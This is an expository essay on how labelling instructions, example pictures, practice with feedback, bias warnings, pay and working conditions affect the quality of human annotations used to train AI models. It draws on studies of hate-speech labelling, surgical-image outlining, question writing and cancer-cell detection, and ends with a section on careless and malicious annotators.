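In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one using detailed guidelines and the other a short definition.

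| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

In the last column, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The first group's 73.9% is a poor result because one label was much more common than the other, so its members would have agreed on about 67% of the posts by chance. The short definition didn't help, and annotators who received it seem to have relied on their own views.

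The experiment did not measure accuracy. Röttger and colleagues argue that on a question like hatefulness, a company must first decide whether to survey opinions or apply one policy. Detailed guidelines help annotators apply a policy, whether or not the policy is good.

Rules can help specialists too. In *NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data*, three experts rated the quality of videos recorded for remote assessment of Parkinson's disease. All three agreed on 47.8% of the finger-tapping videos without guidelines, and on 89.9% of a new set with them. The study had no control group, so practice or easier videos may explain part of the rise. This study, too, measured only agreement.

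### Worked examples

The best evidence on accuracy comes from medical images. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) asked 864 annotators from four companies and Amazon Mechanical Turk to outline surgical instruments. Each annotator received short written instructions, longer ones, or the longer ones with example pictures, and the researchers compared the results with reference outlines.

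The longer text brought no measurable improvement over the short one. Adding pictures reduced severe errors, such as missing an instrument altogether, by 13.6% to 52.3% depending on the provider, with a median of 33.9%. Most of the improvement came on difficult images. The groups may have differed in skill, but that is unlikely to explain why all five providers did better with pictures.

Detailed written instructions helped Röttger's annotators but not these, probably because the tasks differ. A written rule can state whether a quoted slur counts as hate speech, but text is a poor way to show what a half-hidden instrument looks like in bad light.

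Good instructions also improved annotations more than checking did. In *Quality Assured* (2024), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues found that when the companies' experienced staff corrected the annotators' outlines, the median score rose by less than 2% at best. The reviewers worked from the same instructions as the annotators, which may be why they left most severe errors uncorrected.

Example pictures can also make people too cautious. In *Validation and tuning of in situ transcriptomics image processing workflows*, workers clicked on bright spots in microscope images. On an image with 287 spots, example pictures raised the share of clicks that were correct from 81% to 95%, but lowered the share of spots found from 76% to 59%. Workers made roughly 40 fewer false clicks but missed about 50 more real spots. They may have learned to ignore spots that didn't resemble the examples, though this result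 comes from only one image.

Annotators who write text can copy the examples they are given too closely. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers had written to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one simple word pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions the workers wrote. In one dataset about the duration of events, all three examples contained "how long", as did 87.6% of the workers' questions.

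This similarity could reflect the task, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to write questions with and without seeing examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. On another task, "What is the name" appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without. With only ten participants, the size of these differences is uncertain, but the increase on both tasks suggests the examples had an effect.

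The copying also affected models. When the researchers trained a model only on questions that followed the pattern, its average score was 24.5% lower on questions that didn't. Training on all the questions reduced the gap to 7.1%, and larger models had smaller gaps. An ordinary test can hide this weakness, because the test questions usually come from workers who saw the same examples.

Adding more examples of the same kind may not help, since copying was strongest in some of the datasets with the most examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each annotator a different random selection from a varied and growing pool. The study did not cover preference comparisons, but annotators who write a chatbot's training prompts could copy examples in the same way.

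### Practice with feedback

Roit, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation*, trained crowdworkers for a difficult language task. For each verb in a sentence, workers wrote questions such as "Who might be arrested?" and marked every answer in the text. The researchers invited people who had done reasonably well in a trial round, gave them short guidelines and two practice rounds of 15 verbs, and emailed each person a list of their errors. Training each worker took about two hours of the worker's time and half an hour of a trainer's. The researchers kept 11 of the 30 people they trained.

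Two of these workers then annotated each verb separately, and a third merged their answers. Agreement was 79.8 out of 100 between individual workers and 84.1 between separate teams of three.

Three of the researchers checked answers for 100 verbs without knowing where each answer came from, and the team measured accuracy against these checked answers. They compared the results with those of an earlier project that used untrained workers.

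| | Trained workers | Earlier, untrained workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of annotations that were correct | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| Share of correct answers found | 95.5% | 70.5% |
| Cost per verb | 54.2 cents | About 51 cents |

This is a large gain for little money, but training may account for only a small part of it. In the earlier project, one worker wrote all the questions for a verb. If one untrained worker finds 70.5% of the answers, two whose omissions are independent will together find 1 − 0.295², or 91%. Real workers tend to overlook the same difficult answers, so the second worker probably contributed less than this. Dropping 19 of the 30 trainees must have helped as well. Isolating the effect of training would have required training a random half of the workers and dropping no one.

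In *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, Duan, Ho and Yin (2022) randomly assigned participants to groups in two experiments, with 949 and 910 participants. People read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to reoffend within two years. One group learned after every answer whether the defendant had reoffended. This group was not significantly more accurate than people who received no feedback.

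Participants had at most 32 cases to learn from, and their median accuracy was close to 50%. A profile of six facts may contain too little information about a person's future for practice to help. Feedback is more likely to help when the answer is visible in the item, as in most labelling.

Practice without correction seems to teach less. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. They had a training session at the start and could later ask questions, but nobody told them which answers were right. By the end they felt significantly more competent and worked faster, but their agreement score had risen only from 0.319 to 0.327.

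Some annotators may still have learned something. The psychologists and communication experts listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence (3.27 per dialogue, up from 2.28), while the teachers, parents and adolescents listed about as many as before. Without a control group or right answers, it is hard to say whether the longer lists were better.

Feedback also teaches annotators what to expect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied people who look for cancerous blood cells. When something is rare, people get used to answering "no" and miss it more often. In a laboratory experiment where 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote of seven missed even more, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for people who are wrong more than half the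 time.

The researchers then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images and either 20% or 50% of the gold questions, on which people received immediate feedback. People in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. Gold questions with the same share of rare cases as the ordinary work are a fair test, but feedback on them can also teach annotators to overlook those cases.

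Epping and colleagues also asked some people for a probability instead of a yes or no. This too reduced misses, and it let them correct the crowd's tendency to give rare cases too low a probability. Image classifiers trained on the corrected labels did better on new images.

### Warnings about bias

Duan and colleagues tested an exercise meant to make people notice racial bias. After a first estimate, participants judged an imaginary defendant identical to the first except for race, and could then revise their answer. The exercise had no significant effect on accuracy or on how equally participants treated black and white defendants. But in the first experiment, even participants who received no help treated the two groups almost equally, so there was little bias for the exercise to remove.

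The researchers also looked at profiles on which black and white participants in an earlier study had disagreed strongly, and found that people were clearly harsher on black defendants. Participants who saw predictions from a program designed to treat both races equally had smaller racial gaps than those who did the exercise. The program's advice may have worked because people tend to move towards whatever opinion they see. In the second experiment, people who saw the majority view of earlier participants were more likely to predict reoffending than people who saw nothing.

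Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) offer more encouraging evidence in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. According to *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023), they found that making workers aware of their possible biases reduced biased labels. *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) also suggests giving workers checklists during the work and having them review their answers afterwards, but presents these as ideas for researchers to test.

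Annotators who are warned about a bias have to correct it without being told in which cases they are wrong. Information about the item is easier to use. For example, when Sap and colleagues told workers a tweet's likely dialect, the workers labelled fewer tweets offensive.

### When the rule is wrong

Training raises agreement by getting everyone to apply the same rule, even on items where the rule is wrong.

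Suppose untrained annotators each judge about 70% of comparisons correctly and err independently. The company then teaches them the misleading rule from the earlier example, to prefer the more detailed answer. This rule gives the right judgement in 90% of comparisons and the wrong one in the rest. After training, each annotator follows it 95% of the time.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
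| Two annotators agree | 58% | 90.5% |
| One annotator is right | 70% | 86% |
| A majority of five is right | 83.7% | 89.9% |
| A majority of five is right where the rule is wrong | 83.7% | 0.1% |

The training improves overall accuracy, but almost all the labels for a tenth of the comparisons are now wrong. If these comparisons concern one subject, the result is the same as in the earlier vaccine example.

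Röttger and colleagues say that when annotators are supposed to apply one standard, the company should respond to their disagreements by checking whether the annotators or the guidelines are at fault. In the example, disagreements no longer help the company find faults in the guidelines after training, because annotators agree just as often where the rule is wrong as where it is right.

A second group of annotators who were not taught the rule would make its errors visible again. If this group were untrained, its majority would contradict the trained majority on about 84% of the items where the rule is wrong and about 16% of the others, so someone reading the contradictions would soon notice a pattern. This would fail if the untrained annotators also believed that more detail is better.

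Publishing the labelling instructions would also let outsiders find mistakes. Rädsch and colleagues examined two years of competitions in medical image analysis and found that 76% had not reported their instructions.

### Pay, time and supervision

Annotators can apply their training only if they have enough time. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Many had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of them felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

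The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter of the workers spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight hours unpaid would earn less than $12 an hour for their total time at the computer.

These figures are what 160 workers reported to a union that campaigns on their behalf, and those workers may not be typical of the workforce. The survey is good evidence of what they experience, but it can't show how many errors the time limits or low pay caused, because nobody compared their labels with correct answers.

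Rädsch's experiments allow a rough comparison between the effects of working conditions and instructions. Instructions with example pictures reduced the odds of a severe error to 0.37 times the odds with the short text. With the same instructions, the odds for a company's annotator were 0.09 times those for a worker on Mechanical Turk. The companies delivered no spam, meaning deliberately poor work done to collect the payment. About 20% of the annotated images from Mechanical Turk were spam, although only workers with long and good records could take part.

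The pictures also helped the companies' annotators more, reducing their severe errors by a median of 34.4%, compared with 13.6% on Mechanical Turk. People rushing through a task for the money may not study the examples.

The companies did better work even though they charged only 24.5% to 81.5% of what the researchers paid for the same images on Mechanical Turk, so higher pay can't be the whole explanation. The companies employ annotators directly, usually in shared offices, in small teams with an experienced supervisor. Their annotators also spend more hours a week labelling and more often depend on it as their main income. The study can't separate the effects of these differences, but together they seem to matter more than the instructions did.

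The effect of time depends on why people work fast. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine as they gained experience. They spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on, so speed alone was a poor sign of bad work. But these annotators chose their own pace, and a deadline that leaves no time to read a long answer could have a quite different effect.

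### Ignorance, carelessness and malice

Education works best for annotators who want to label correctly but do not know a relevant rule or fact. It can also reduce bias that comes from misunderstanding, such as unfamiliarity with a dialect. Firmly held prejudice is harder to change, though a precise rule may leave fewer cases to the annotator's judgement.

Education often can't prevent carelessness because it doesn't change the incentive to rush. Suppose a company pays 50 cents per comparison. An annotator who reads both answers for two minutes earns $15 an hour, while one who guesses after 20 seconds earns $90 until someone notices. The second annotator could learn to do the job properly from better guidelines, but would then earn a sixth as much. The company would have to change how it pays annotators or check their work more often.

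Education both hinders and helps malicious annotators. It hinders them by making honest annotators more consistent, so that crude sabotage is easier to detect. In the earlier example, honest annotators agreed 73% of the time, and about one in ten of them looked as suspicious as a saboteur who reversed one choice in five. If detailed rules raise honest agreement to 93.7%, as in Röttger's experiment, two honest annotators will agree on about 47 of 50 shared items, while the saboteur will agree with an honest annotator on about 38. Only about one honest annotator in 20,000 would score that low by chance.

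This helps only where the rules settle the answer, and only against someone who lies often. Training can also teach a patient saboteur which wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes and which borderline choices reviewers accept. Immediate feedback on gold questions reveals which items were tests. A company can limit this by teaching with one set of items and checking with a separate, secret set, but honest annotators will then never learn what they got wrong on the secret set.
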